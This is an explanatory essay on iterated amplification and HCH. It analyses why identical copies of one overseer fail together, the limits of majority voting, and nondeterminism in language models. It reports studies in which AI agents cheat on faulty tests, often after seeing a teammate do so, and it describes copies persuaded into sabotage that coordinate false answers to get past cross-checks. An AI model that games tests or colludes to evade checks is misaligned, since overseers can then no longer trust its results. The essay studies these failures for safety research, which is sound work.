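# Correlated failures among identical copies of one human overseer

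## Background: answering questions with many copies of one person

Iterated amplification is a proposal for supervising AI systems on tasks too large for any one person to judge. It splits a hard question into smaller questions, and splits those again, until each is simple enough for one person to answer in a short sitting. In the idealised version, copies of the same trusted person answer every piece, with as many copies as the work requires. The copies share that person's good judgement and blind spots, so a question that misleads one copy misleads every other copy who reads it, and having a second copy check the first doesn't correct the error. These failures are correlated, and how much they matter depends on how many misleading questions exist and whether anybody can find them beforehand.

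### A question and its parts

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a person who must decide which of two designs for a public transit system is better. She asks copies of herself which design would be more useful, which would cost less in total, and what risks each one carries, instead of studying both plans in full. The copy who gets the cost question has seen nothing else. She splits it into questions about construction, maintenance, and costs that are never billed, such as disruption during construction. The copy who gets the construction question asks another copy to find comparable projects and report what they cost, then judges how much this project differs from them. Each copy combines the answers to her subquestions and reports to whoever asked her.

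The whole structure is an amplification tree. Each copy answering one question is a node, and the person whose copies fill the tree is the overseer. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described the limiting case in January 2016 and called it HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". In his example, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. Hugh is therefore consulting a copy of himself, who may consult another copy, and so on without limit. Christiano offered HCH as the most precise account he then had of a person's "enlightened judgment", roughly what the person would conclude with unlimited help from himself, though he granted that it had plenty of problems.

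Much of the reason for using copies of one person, where a real organisation would hire specialists, is that the work involves value judgements. In the transit case, somebody must decide how to weigh cost against dependability and which risks are tolerable. It is hard to say whose judgement the final answer expresses if the nodes hold different values, whereas copies of one well-chosen person should give the answer that person would have reached with far more time. An institution can also vet one person more carefully than it could vet a million. Christiano and colleagues note that copies trained only to solve the problem in front of them avoid the office politics and conflicting preferences of an ordinary team.

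However, a good person may not make a good hierarchy. In 2022 Udell, then a doctoral student in philosophy, argued that HCH would share its overseer's goals and would not manipulate anyone if the overseer would not. A reader replied that someone with a trillion dollars might well do things they would never do otherwise. A node with an enormous staff of copies is in much the same position.

### What stands in for the copies

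Developers could train a model to imitate a person's answers, since they cannot copy the person. Iterated amplification, also called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), is a method for training such a model. It involves a human expert, H, and the model being trained, X. In the amplification step, H answers a question by asking copies of X a series of subquestions and using their replies. H with these helpers should do better than X alone. In the distillation step, X learns to produce the team's answer directly. The two steps then repeat with the improved X. Because human time is expensive, Christiano and colleagues also train a second model, H′, to predict which subquestions H would ask and how H would combine the replies. H′ then replaces H in generating X's training data.

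At the start, X answers at random, so H can rely only on herself. X first learns to answer the simplest questions. H can then use those answers to handle slightly harder questions, which X also learns to answer, and so on. If all goes well, X ends up approximating an exponentially large team of copies of H, although no such team ever existed and X need not break questions into parts.

The experiments on this method were small. They used five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a 64-point network, and a hand-written program played the human's part. The models learned the puzzles almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers. They needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program for each puzzle, while ordinary supervised learning took tens of millions of examples. These results are decent evidence that the training loop is stable. Christiano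 and colleagues acknowledge that they are no evidence that people can split up real questions in this way.

Imitation does not remove the person's weaknesses. Christiano pointed out in 2016 that inputs which cause people to behave badly would also cause a competent imitator to behave badly. Training may also add flaws that the person never had.

### What counts as a failure

A failure here is an answer that is badly wrong or that the overseer no longer gives in good faith. The familiar kind is plain error, where the overseer is still trying to help. For example, the copy estimating construction costs might pick unsuitable projects for comparison, or misplace a decimal point and report a tenth of the true figure.

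An overseer may stop answering in good faith. Christiano used the word "attack" for any sequence of messages that makes an agent stop cooperating with the person at the other end, whether or not an enemy wrote them. Udell's examples include a persuasive ideological argument and a credible threat, which worries him more. In his example of a threat, a node runs a theorem prover for an innocent purpose and gets a valid proof that copies of the researcher will be tortured unless he acts in a certain way. If he can't find a flaw in the proof, he may comply. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, uses the phrase "go insane" for what such inputs do to the agents.

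An honest mistake and an answer given in bad faith both count as failures, but the difference matters to whoever is checking. A node that has made an honest mistake will answer a follow-up question honestly and may well correct itself, while a node acting in bad faith has a reason to make its answer look sound and to word it to persuade the node above.

Some bad outcomes occur even when no node fails. In an example from the FAQ, the operator wants to raise YouTube's revenue, and one group of agents proposes more views as a subgoal. Another group pursues views competently without knowing that they are meant to raise revenue, for instance by counting every view three times. The fault lies in how the tree divided the work, and it could arise just as easily among a thousand different people.

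### How failures accumulate

Suppose that each answer fails with probability p and that failures are independent, so that one node's failure makes another's no more and no less likely. A single answer is then sound with probability 1 − p, and all N answers are sound with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one failure is what remains:

1 − (1 − p)^N

Let p be one in a million, a standard that few human experts could meet. If every node above the bottom level asks ten subquestions, the number of nodes passes a thousand after three rounds of splitting, a million after six and a billion after nine.

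| Answers (N) | Expected number of failures | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 0.001 | About 0.1% |
| One million | 1 | About 63% |
| One billion | 1,000 | Practically certain |

While the number of answers, N, is small compared with a million, the chance of at least one unsound answer grows in proportion to N. It approaches certainty as N grows further. At a billion answers, the chance that all of them are sound is about one in 10^434.

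The formula covers failures anywhere in the tree, but whether a failure spoils the top answer depends on what the nodes above do with it. Failures can also accumulate through training, without a literal tree. Christiano warned in 2016 that repeated amplification could raise even an exponentially small failure probability to nearly 1. A mild version of this accumulation appeared in the 2018 puzzles, where the amplified team was slightly less accurate than X was on problems one level shallower, because each correct answer required several correct subanswers.

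This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the copies fail independently. Suppose instead that failure depends only on the question, that one question in a million causes it, and that a million identical copies all receive the same randomly drawn question. The chance that any copy fails is then one in a million instead of 63%, but if one copy fails, all million do.

### Chance failures and shared ones

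Christiano illustrated this distinction using himself as the overseer. He supposed that on one day in every million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. Such a lapse is random and affects one copy without affecting the others, so a large group is very unlikely to contain more than one bad member. A suitable way of combining the copies might therefore cut the rate to one day in a billion. He called the problem of finding such a method reliability amplification. The FAQ also uses the term for ordinary errors, where the aim is to combine agents that answer correctly, say, 80% of the time into a group that is right with arbitrarily high probability.

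His other case was a clever argument that persuades a copy of him to sabotage the joint work. If ten copies see the same argument, all ten become saboteurs. This is a deterministic failure, meaning that the same question produces it in every identical copy. The questions that have this effect on a given overseer make up the failure set. Christiano called the corresponding problem security amplification, which means combining agents into a group that is harder to attack than any of its members. He hoped the group could do this by breaking a dangerous input into pieces so simple that no single copy ever sees the whole danger, rather than by adding votes. He measured success by how hard it is to find a bad input. If finding one is exponentially difficult, he argued, then in practice nobody will encounter any.

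Christiano thought both problems could probably be solved, but his case for the second depends on the further conjecture that copies who each see only small, simple pieces of a task can still do sophisticated work together. Some skills seem hard to divide this way. For example, a translator who is never allowed to read the whole sentence translates it worse, and Christiano accepted that loss.

### The discussion since 2016

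Christiano's first posts on the two problems appeared within a week of each other in October 2016, and the example of the ten copies comes from a later post. Reading that later post in 2018 changed how Saunders pictured the overseer. He had mostly imagined someone who had between 15 minutes and a day to read whatever seemed relevant. But the version Christiano was most confident in used a low-bandwidth overseer, who may read only inputs from a small finite set and could in principle be replaced by a lookup table. Saunders became more nervous about the whole approach, because such an overseer cannot use the tacit knowledge that people bring to a task when they see all of it. Christiano later added a note to one of the 2016 posts conceding that meta-execution, his procedure for splitting up inputs, could not work on its own.

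Udell was more hopeful in 2022. He proposed rules about which topics the overseer may explore, narrow channels between nodes, and extra nodes to inspect the transcripts of the others. He argued that together these would make the problem tractable, though they would require more computation and mean refusing some questions. One commenter thought he had understated the difficulties of each remedy, and pointed out that an outside adversary could search for a message that looks harmless until the tree begins to process it.

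There is now little discussion of this approach. One person searched the forum LessWrong for "security amplification" and "meta-execution", found a single passing reference in three years, and asked whether researchers no longer thought the problem important, had run out of ideas, or were too few to work on everything. Developers still plan to use AI to help supervise AI, often under the name "amplified oversight", but they rarely discuss identical copies of one overseer.

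Engineers, meanwhile, have started building the trees, with a language model where the person would be. In the approach of *Recursive Language Models* (2025), a model splits up a long task, calls language models on the pieces and assembles the replies. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the scheme in one line that could almost serve as a definition of HCH:

RLM(q, C) = M(q, RLM(q₁, C₁), RLM(q₂, C₂), …)

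Here M is the model, q is the question and C is the text it concerns. No single call reads all of C. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that every computable problem has a recursive decomposition, but not that a given model will find it or answer the pieces correctly.

Results so far vary. In one test in *DAR* (2026), GPT-5.1 served as both supervisor and worker, with up to 50 worker calls, and its accuracy on a task called Airline was 0.125, compared with 0.863 with a direct prompt. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model trained for recursive work delegated more often than its untrained base and scored 12.4 points higher on average. Neither figure distinguishes shared failures from other causes of error.

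Most of these systems exist to handle long documents and long tasks, and no trusted person vouches for their answers. But fifty calls to one model all use the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. A passage that misleads the model in one call will tend to mislead it in the next, unless randomness in its choice of words happens to produce a different response.

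## When two copies count as identical

Copies of one person share the same past, just as calls to one model share the same weights. Whether the copies or calls must also make the same mistake depends on what else they share. "Identical copies fail identically" can mean several things, and some of them allow one copy to fail where another succeeds.

### Three grades of identity

In the weakest sense, two copies are identical if they are the same person. They have the same education, habits and values, but one may be rested and the other exhausted, or one may have read something that morning that the other did not. An ordinary person consulted on two occasions is identical across them only in this sense.

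A stricter standard requires the same person in the same mental state, with the same memories, mood and fatigue. Copies that begin this way can still diverge, because small chance events in a brain, or in a simulation of one, may determine which thought comes first. For example, at the node that estimates construction costs for the transit system, one copy might think of a deep tunnel as the comparable project and overestimate badly, while another thinks of a tramline and gets it about right.

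The third and strictest standard also requires every chance event to go the same way in both copies. It is the only standard that guarantees word-for-word identical answers to the same input, and it does so almost by definition. Nobody can meet it with a living brain, but it is a realistic engineering goal for software.

### What counts as the input

We can use any of the three grades to infer something about failure only if the copies receive the same input, a condition that is easy to apply too loosely. The input is everything that reaches a copy before it answers, including the instructions, earlier messages, any documents, and the order in which they arrive. If two nodes must both estimate the cost of a tunnel, but only one has first read a remark that the budget is tight, their inputs differ even though their question is the same.

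Engineers who study software failures use a similarly broad definition of input. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes a nuclear reactor's safety system, which reads temperatures, pressures and flow rates at regular intervals. Whether the program responds correctly to one set of readings also depends on values it stored earlier, so the paper treats the whole sequence of readings as a single input. For a copied overseer, the moment of copying is a convenient dividing line, with anything earlier belonging to the starting state and anything that reaches the copy later belonging to the input.

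One sentence in the instructions can greatly change the result. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. When the instructions also said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. Only 4 of 68 cheated in teams whose instructions lacked that sentence and whose shared record of past work was empty.

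### Failure probability and the failure set

Hold the overseer's starting state fixed, let x be the whole input, and let r stand for the random events that occur while a copy works on it. Write v(x, r) = 1 if the answer is a failure and v(x, r) = 0 if it is sound. The failure probability is then

θ(x) = P(v(x, r) = 1)

where the probability is over the random events r.

The notation comes from Eckhardt and Lee's *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), which studies systems where several programs, written separately to one specification, vote on the output. Each program scores 1 on the inputs it gets wrong and 0 on the rest. Littlewood and colleagues call the inputs that score 1 the program's failure set. In this model a finished program is deterministic, and chance enters through the choice of programmer. θ(x) is the proportion of a population of programmers whose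 programs would fail on x.

The meaning of θ(x) depends on what varies. If θ(x) = 0.3 describes one overseer, each copy has a 30% chance of failing on x, and a second copy may well succeed where the first failed. If it instead describes a group of people who each answer x the same way every time, 30% of them always fail on x, and a thousand copies of any one of those people will all fail.

In these terms, deterministic failures occur on questions with θ(x) = 1, which make up the overseer's failure set, and random lapses occur on questions where θ(x) is between 0 and 1. Some lapses are much more random than others. At θ(x) = 0.999, ten copies will all fail about 99% of the time, so the question is practically part of the failure set. Requiring θ(x) to be exactly 1 is an idealisation anyway, because a person could always misread a misleading question and get the right answer by accident.

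If two copies fail independently on question x, each with probability θ(x), both fail with probability θ(x)². The chance that exactly one fails is 2θ(x)(1 − θ(x)), which peaks at one half when θ(x) = 0.5 and falls to zero when θ(x) is 0 or 1. Comparing two copies' answers can therefore reveal an occasional error, but it cannot distinguish a question that every copy gets right from one that every copy gets wrong.

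### Snapshots, weekdays and seeds

Suppose a technician scans the overseer and starts two copies from that snapshot. They share a mental state, so they have the same θ(x) for every input and can differ only through later random events. This complicates Christiano's example of the urge to watch the world burn. The urge leaves the other copies unaffected only if it arises after the scan, because every copy in the tree starts with any urge the overseer already had. But the snapshot doesn't change, so its owners can test it at length before they rely on it.

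A woman who answers the same question on Monday and Friday meets only the weakest standard, because by Friday she may be tired or have learned something. If her answers differ, that doesn't show that either was a random lapse, one that would vary between copies in the same state. Her Monday state might fail on that question every time and her Friday state never. A repeated mistake doesn't prove much either, since she may remember what she said.

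A simulation can meet the strictest standard. Its random events usually come from a series of random-looking numbers that the computer generates from one starting number, the seed. If an operator reruns a simulated overseer with the same snapshot, input and seed, it gives the same answer, provided the machine does its arithmetic in the same way. With a new seed, the two runs share only a starting state.

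Reusing a seed makes a run easier to reproduce, but it also means that copies that receive the same input will lapse together. Suppose θ(x), the chance that a copy fails on input x, is one in a thousand. Two copies given x will both fail one time in a million if they have separate seeds, and one time in a thousand if they share a seed.

### Language models at zero temperature

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and then picks one. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 1, the model draws tokens according to their probabilities. Lower settings favour the most probable tokens more strongly, and at zero the model always takes the most probable one. Two calls with the same text at a temperature above zero are like two copies from one snapshot that experience different random events. At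 zero, the two calls should in principle be identical in the strictest sense.

Two copies given the same input often don't produce identical outputs. Anthropic warns developers that results will not be fully deterministic even at temperature zero. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines sent a large model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

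Identical copies of a model can give different answers to the same prompt because of rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of a sum affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different word.

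The server gives the same outputs whenever it processes exactly the same set of requests, but the variation looks random to a user, who cannot see the other requests. Littlewood and colleagues similarly note that a failure in ordinary software may be hard to reproduce because it depends on what other programs on the computer are doing.

Thinking Machines rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected the results, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The new arithmetic was slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. Newer methods have reduced the slowdown. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports repeatable arithmetic with minimal overhead, and *Detent* (2026) achieves it at close to normal speed on vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models. Whoever runs the model must still keep the rest of the system constant, because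 the type of chip and the way the model is divided among chips can also alter the numbers, according to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026).

Outside customers have less control, and some cannot set the temperature at all. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting, as does DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave R1 the same problem twice with the temperature nominally at zero. The two derivations differed but reached the same correct answer.

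That result shows that different wording need not mean a different outcome. Feynman was born in Queens, which is in New York City, so both versions of his birthplace are true. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found distinct outputs in about 24% of repeated runs of GPT-4o mini at zero temperature, and in nearly every run at 0.7. These figures measure variation in text, and a model could phrase one mistake in eighty ways and still have θ(x) = 1.

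When a model is confidently wrong, rounding differences probably do little to keep its copies from making the same mistake. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these differences barely change token probabilities near 0 or 1 and matter mostly between 0.2 and 0.8. Their effect on long answers is less predictable. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that small early differences can change a reasoning model's line of thought and eventually affect its accuracy.

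Lowering the temperature can create deterministic failures. Suppose a model answers a true/false question with one token and is wrong 60% of the time at a temperature of 1. At zero it is always wrong, while it always answers correctly a question it used to get wrong 40% of the time. *GYROval* (2026) cites a similar warning by Miller, with a true/false example in which the variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4. Failure probabilities have those variances if they start evenly spread between 0 and 1 and then each move to the nearer end.

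### Persuasion, coordination and shared bias

Copies can also fail together because one influences another. In Vaid's experiments, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. The weights were the same in both conditions, but the shared record, which was part of the input, was different. Separating the copies is a good way to distinguish this kind of failure from an identical one, which needs no contact. If the second copy no longer makes the mistake when it cannot see the first copy's work, the mistake was passing between them.

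Some readers are more likely than others to follow a bad example, and copies of the same reader share that susceptibility. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat in Vaid's tests and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In a tree of copies of a more suggestible model, every copy that saw the record would be at risk of cheating too.

Coordination requires copies to fit their answers to one another in pursuit of some aim. Two copies who both misplace a decimal point are not coordinating, even if their wrong figures match exactly. Correlated failure can lead to coordination, though, as when the same argument persuades ten copies to become saboteurs, who then settle on a false figure that will survive cross-checking. They might not even need to exchange messages, since each can guess what the others will choose. Cutting the channels between copies makes coordination harder, but it doesn't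 stop the argument from persuading each of them.

Different people may share a bias because they learned from the same textbook or find the same things difficult. Eckhardt and Lee noted that choosing programs independently does not make their failures independent. In a group of different people, θ(x), the proportion who fail on question x, may be high for some questions, but as long as it is below 1, somebody gets the answer right. Copies of one person all fail on any question in that person's failure set.

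### What is left of the premise

Copies of one overseer have the same failure probability, θ(x), if they start in the same state and receive the same complete input x. If θ(x) = 1, they all fail, whatever random events occur. If θ(x) is between 0 and 1, some may fail while others succeed, unless they also share the same random events. For example, two copies from one snapshot may respond differently because their thoughts happen to wander in different directions. Copies in different states may also respond differently to the same input, just as one woman may answer the same question differently on Monday and Friday.

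This weaker version preserves the original worry, because an overseer can be unpredictable in wording, mood and the examples that come to mind, and still fall for a particular argument every time.

Theoretical work on debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue and a human judges, has modelled the overseer's answers as either fixed or random. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) first models human judgement as a function that always returns the same answer to the same question. It then allows each answer to be an independent random draw, which corresponds to copies in the same state with fresh random events. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses the fixed function, while *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) uses independent draws. Neither choice alone captures a failure set. Brown-Cohen and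 colleagues define the correct result as the one that follows from the judge's answers, so if the judge reliably falls for a bad argument, their model counts the outcome as correct.

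## Why asking more copies does not remove a fixed failure

Suppose the designers of an amplification tree give every question to several copies of the overseer and accept the majority answer. If one copy loses focus and misplaces a decimal point, the others outvote her. How much this helps depends on how the failure probability θ(x) varies across questions, so the average of θ(x) over all questions is a surprisingly poor guide to the benefit of voting.

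### The majority-vote formula

Take an odd number of copies, k, so that votes cannot tie. If they share a starting state and an input x but not their random events, each fails with probability θ(x), independently of the others. The number of failures then follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in k tosses of a biased coin. The chance of exactly j failures is

P(j failures) = C(k, j) · θ(x)^j · (1 − θ(x))^(k − j)

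where C(k, j) is the number of ways to pick j copies out of k. The vote fails when more than half the copies fail, and averaging over the questions gives the overall failure rate:

E(k) = average over x of P(Binomial(k, θ(x)) > k/2)

The binomial formula has to be applied to θ(x) for each question before the results are averaged. Averaging θ(x) first assumes that every question is equally hard, and usually makes the vote look far more reliable than it is.

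For three copies the chance of failure on a single question simplifies to 3θ² − 2θ³.

| θ(x), one copy | Three copies | 101 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.8% | Practically 0 |
| 0.4 | 35% | About 2% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 65% | About 98% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

Voting pushes each question towards whichever outcome was already more likely. A question that defeats one copy 60% of the time defeats a panel of 101 almost every time, so the extra copies have removed the 40% chance of a sound answer. As k grows, the proportion of copies that fail settles down to θ(x) by the law of large numbers. The vote then almost always succeeds if θ(x) is below one half and almost always fails if it is above. At exactly one half it remains a coin toss. The failure rate that remains however many copies vote is the voting floor:

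floor = share of questions with θ(x) > ½, plus half the share with θ(x) = ½

Convergence is slow when θ(x) is close to 0.5. At θ(x) = 0.4, 101 copies reduce the failure rate to about 2%, but at 0.49 it takes about ten thousand copies to reach the same rate.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) proves this limit for any distribution of failure rates across questions, as part of a model of when teams of language models outperform a single one. The paper cautions that the formula treats every failing copy as a vote for the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. If θ(x) = 0.6 but the failures divide evenly among three different wrong answers, each of those gets 20% of the votes and the right answer wins with 40%. When θ(x) = 1, the right answer cannot win this way, because no copy ever proposes a sound answer.

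### A trillion questions

Suppose the average failure rate is one in a million and there are a trillion (10¹²) questions. Asking one copy per question gives a million failures on average, however the failures are distributed across questions, but the effect of voting depends on that distribution.

| How the failures arise | One copy | Three copies | Five copies | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random lapses, spread evenly over all questions | 1,000,000 | 3 | 0.00001 | 0 |
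| Random lapses, all on 100 million questions with θ = 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 29,800 | 985 | 0 |
| One tenth deterministic, the rest evenly spread lapses | 1,000,000 | 100,002 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| All deterministic | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

In the first row every question has θ = 10⁻⁶. A majority of three copies fails with probability about 3 × 10⁻¹², or about three times in a trillion questions. A majority of five fails only if at least three copies lapse at once, which has probability about 10 × 10⁻¹⁸, so the expected number of failures in a trillion questions falls to about 0.00001. This is about as well as redundancy can work, and people who propose a vote tend to have this case in mind.

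The second row also has only random lapses, but five copies still leave nearly a thousand failures because the lapses fall on a small group of slightly tricky questions. More copies would still solve the problem, since eleven are enough to bring the expected number of failures well below one.

In the third row, 100,000 questions belong to the failure set. Three copies remove nearly all the lapses, and so 90% of all failures, which is well worth tripling the work. Going from three copies to a million would prevent about two more failures. A designer who saw only the first improvement might well expect the next to be similar.

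These figures assume a trillion different questions. The same question may appear many times in a tree, which changes how the failures cluster but not the average.

### Condorcet's theorem and misleading problems

The Marquis de Condorcet published the best-known argument for expecting a large enough vote to be right in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states his theorem for a choice between two options, one of them correct. If voters are right or wrong independently of one another, and each has the same probability, above one half, of being right, then a larger group is more likely to reach the correct majority decision, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

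The theorem only requires voters to be slightly better than chance. If voters are right 51% of the time, a group of 100,000 would be right with probability 0.99999999987, according to Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*. They regard this as a reason to doubt the premises, since nobody believes that large electorates are infallible.

They object to the assumption that voters are independent, and their objection applies even when voters never communicate. They imagine a government in late 2007 that asks a panel of economists, without letting them confer, whether a recession is coming. The economists all read the same public data, which make the banks look healthier than they are, and most interpret the data with the same theory. If one economist is wrong, the data were probably misleading, so the next is probably wrong too. Causes unrelated to the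 data could also correlate their answers, such as bad weather that gives them all headaches.

Dietrich and Spiekermann restore independence by holding the whole problem fixed, including the evidence, the shared theories and the weather. Each economist then has some chance of being right, and one economist's answer gives no information about another's. θ(x) is likewise defined with the problem fixed. Their "problem-specific competence" is 1 − θ(x), and θ(x) is below one half for their easy problems and above one half for their difficult ones.

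They give an example in which this makes Condorcet's conclusion fail. Half the problems are easy, and each voter gets them right 99% of the time. The other half are difficult, and each voter gets them right 49% of the time. One voter is right on 74% of all problems, well above half, but a very large group is right on only 50%, because it gets every easy problem right and every difficult one wrong. Three voters score 74.2%, slightly better than one, because they gain more on the easy problems than they lose on the difficult ones. A group of seven is already worse than a single voter.

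To rule out such cases, their theorem requires problems with competence of 0.6 to be at least as common as those with 0.4, and likewise for every other pair of values equally far above and below 0.5. Under that condition, larger groups do better, but their accuracy converges to the share of easy problems plus half the share of borderline ones. A panel that finds 80% of problems easy and 20% difficult will approach 80% accuracy, and the remaining 20% error is the voting floor.

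The condition probably holds for a well-chosen overseer, since most of her questions are ones she nearly always gets right. Dietrich and Spiekermann show in an appendix that problems with a competence of exactly 0 or 1 do not affect whether the group improves with size, so a failure set limits how much voting can help but does not stop it from helping on other questions.

Their premises also fit identical copies better than they fit people. Human voters differ in ability, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the main threat to the claim that larger groups do better, because each new member may be worse than the last. Everything that influences a whole electorate is also hard to list. Copies from one snapshot with separate random events are equally competent by construction, and their errors are independent once the input is fixed. The limit therefore applies to them almost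 exactly.

An earlier model by Dietrich and List (2004) is even closer to the situation of the copies, because its jurors all have the same evidence. They proved that as the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority converges to the probability that the evidence is not misleading. They also found that even an arbitrarily large jury may be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt, depending on how strict that standard is.

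That second finding matters to a designer who hopes to use disagreement as an alarm, because it concerns what an observer can conclude from a vote. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) considers nine hypothetical voters who each err 20% of the time in ordinary cases and 80% of the time in the 10% of cases where something has misled them all. The majority is wrong 11.57% of the time, compared with 1.96% if the misleading cases never occur. Raising the error rate in misleading cases to 90% barely changes the overall figure, to 11.75%, but 24% of unanimous votes are then wrong.

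This affects which votes a checker should review. Checking close votes first, as most people would, is right in the milder version of the model. In the harsher version, it leaves 9.98% of verdicts wrong, while using the same number of checks on unanimous votes first leaves 6.73%. The checker in this model errs only 2% of the time, even on the misleading cases. Another copy of the overseer would not help on a question in the failure set, because every copy fails there and the copies may never disagree about whether the answer is sound.

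### Why the average and the correlation are not enough

A designer who cannot measure θ(x) for every question might instead measure how often one copy fails and how often two copies fail on the same question. These two rates give the correlation between copies' failures, but they do not determine the floor.

Suppose one overseer has θ(x) = 0.4 on half the questions and 0 on the rest, and another has θ(x) = 0.8 on a tenth of the questions and about 0.133 on the rest. Both fail on 20% of questions on average, and both have a variance of 0.04 in θ(x). Two copies of either overseer fail together 8% of the time, and the correlation between their failures is 0.25. But the first overseer's floor is 0, because its θ(x) never reaches one half, and the second's is 10%.

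| Copies voting | First overseer fails | Second overseer fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 17.6% | 13.3% |
| 5 | 15.9% | 11.2% |
| 101 | About 1% | 10% |
| Limit | 0 | 10% |

With three or five copies, the second overseer looks better. Both overseers produce the same number of failing pairs, but the second overseer's pairs are more often concentrated in the same lost vote. With three copies, for example, a vote in which all of them fail accounts for three failing pairs. A pilot test with a handful of copies could therefore lead a designer to choose the overseer who will do much worse with many copies.

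Anchan and Sen point out that the floor depends on the whole distribution of θ(x). In one simple distribution from their paper, the "common shock", all the copies share a single random outcome with probability ρ and otherwise fail independently. If the average failure rate ε is below one half, the floor is ρε. With the numbers above, that gives 0.25 × 0.2 = 5%, a third answer from the same average and correlation.

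The two measurements do at least limit how bad the floor can be. Anchan and Sen prove that it is at most

ρε(1 − ε) / [ρε(1 − ε) + (½ − ε)²]

For the two overseers, this is about 31%. An overseer could get arbitrarily close to that figure with θ(x) just above 0.5 on 31% of questions and about 0.07 on the rest.

When failures are rare, the bound is roughly 4ρε. In the example of a trillion questions with a tenth of the failures deterministic, ε is one in a million and ρ is about 0.1. Someone who knew only those two numbers could conclude that unlimited voting would leave between 0 and 400,000 failures. The true figure is 100,000. The upper limit is useful, but the range still includes a system with no lasting failures.

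The bound also helps a designer with a fixed budget choose between asking more copies and giving one copy more time. Longer thought also has a floor, the error rate that remains when extra time stops helping. Anchan and Sen show that the method with the lower floor is better when the budget is large enough. In their illustration, one sample fails 5.5% of the time and the correlation is 0.12, which puts the voting floor at no more than 3.1%. If unlimited thinking would still leave more than 3.1% of answers wrong, voting is the better use of a large budget, whatever form the correlation takes. More time may well be the better choice for an overseer who makes mistakes because she is rushed.

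### Christiano's three agents

Christiano's October 2016 proposal for reliability amplification was more elaborate than a majority vote. Three randomly drawn agents talk, and then each proposes an action. Each agent marks which of the three proposals it approves of, and the group adopts the one with the most approvals, breaking ties at random.

He had good reason to add the conversation. A simple majority vote works when there is one right answer, but many tasks have a range of acceptable ones. Suppose each agent picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If the agents with good answers cannot recognise one another's as good, nothing distinguishes the bad answer from the rest, and the failure rate can never fall below 1%. The agents therefore have to negotiate a consensus before they can outvote those with the bad answer.

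The scheme assumes that each agent is bad with some small probability ε, whatever question it receives, and is otherwise good, meaning it behaves well on every input. Most of the time, all three agents are good. The probability that two or more are bad is about 3ε², which is small enough to ignore, so the case that matters is exactly one bad agent, with probability about 3ε. If the group then chose a proposal at random, the bad agent's would win a third of the time, and the overall failure rate would be ε, the same as for a single agent.

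Any improvement must therefore come from the two good agents recognising each other, or recognising good proposals, better than chance. If they always do, the failure rate falls from ε to about 3ε². Christiano hoped that even a small advantage would be enough, because a group of three can serve as one member of a larger group and the gains multiply. But this can take many rounds. If the bad proposal wins 30% of the time instead of 33%, each round cuts the failure rate by a tenth, so a tenfold reduction takes 22 rounds. If every round combines three groups and no trained model stands in for them, 22 rounds would require 3²², or about 31 billion, agents.

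Christiano listed further difficulties. In a task with many steps, three agents may each have a different long-term plan, and once the group follows one plan, the other two agents may be unable to continue it if the agent who made it fails. He concluded that the agents would need a shared plan that any of them could continue. The argument also requires agents of roughly equal ability, because a bad agent much cleverer than the other two could steer the conversation or propose something harmful without their noticing. Arguing also leaves the agents less time for the task.

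One commenter objected that the approach needs a small probability of failure on every input. If the agents are very likely to fail on some question, the scheme raises the failure rate there, just as voting does at θ = 0.6. Another asked whether the mechanism relied on independence, since combining three identical agents would achieve nothing. Christiano agreed and said that by "good agent" he meant one that is good on all inputs. He added that security amplification was meant to handle agents that are mostly good but fail on a small fraction of inputs.

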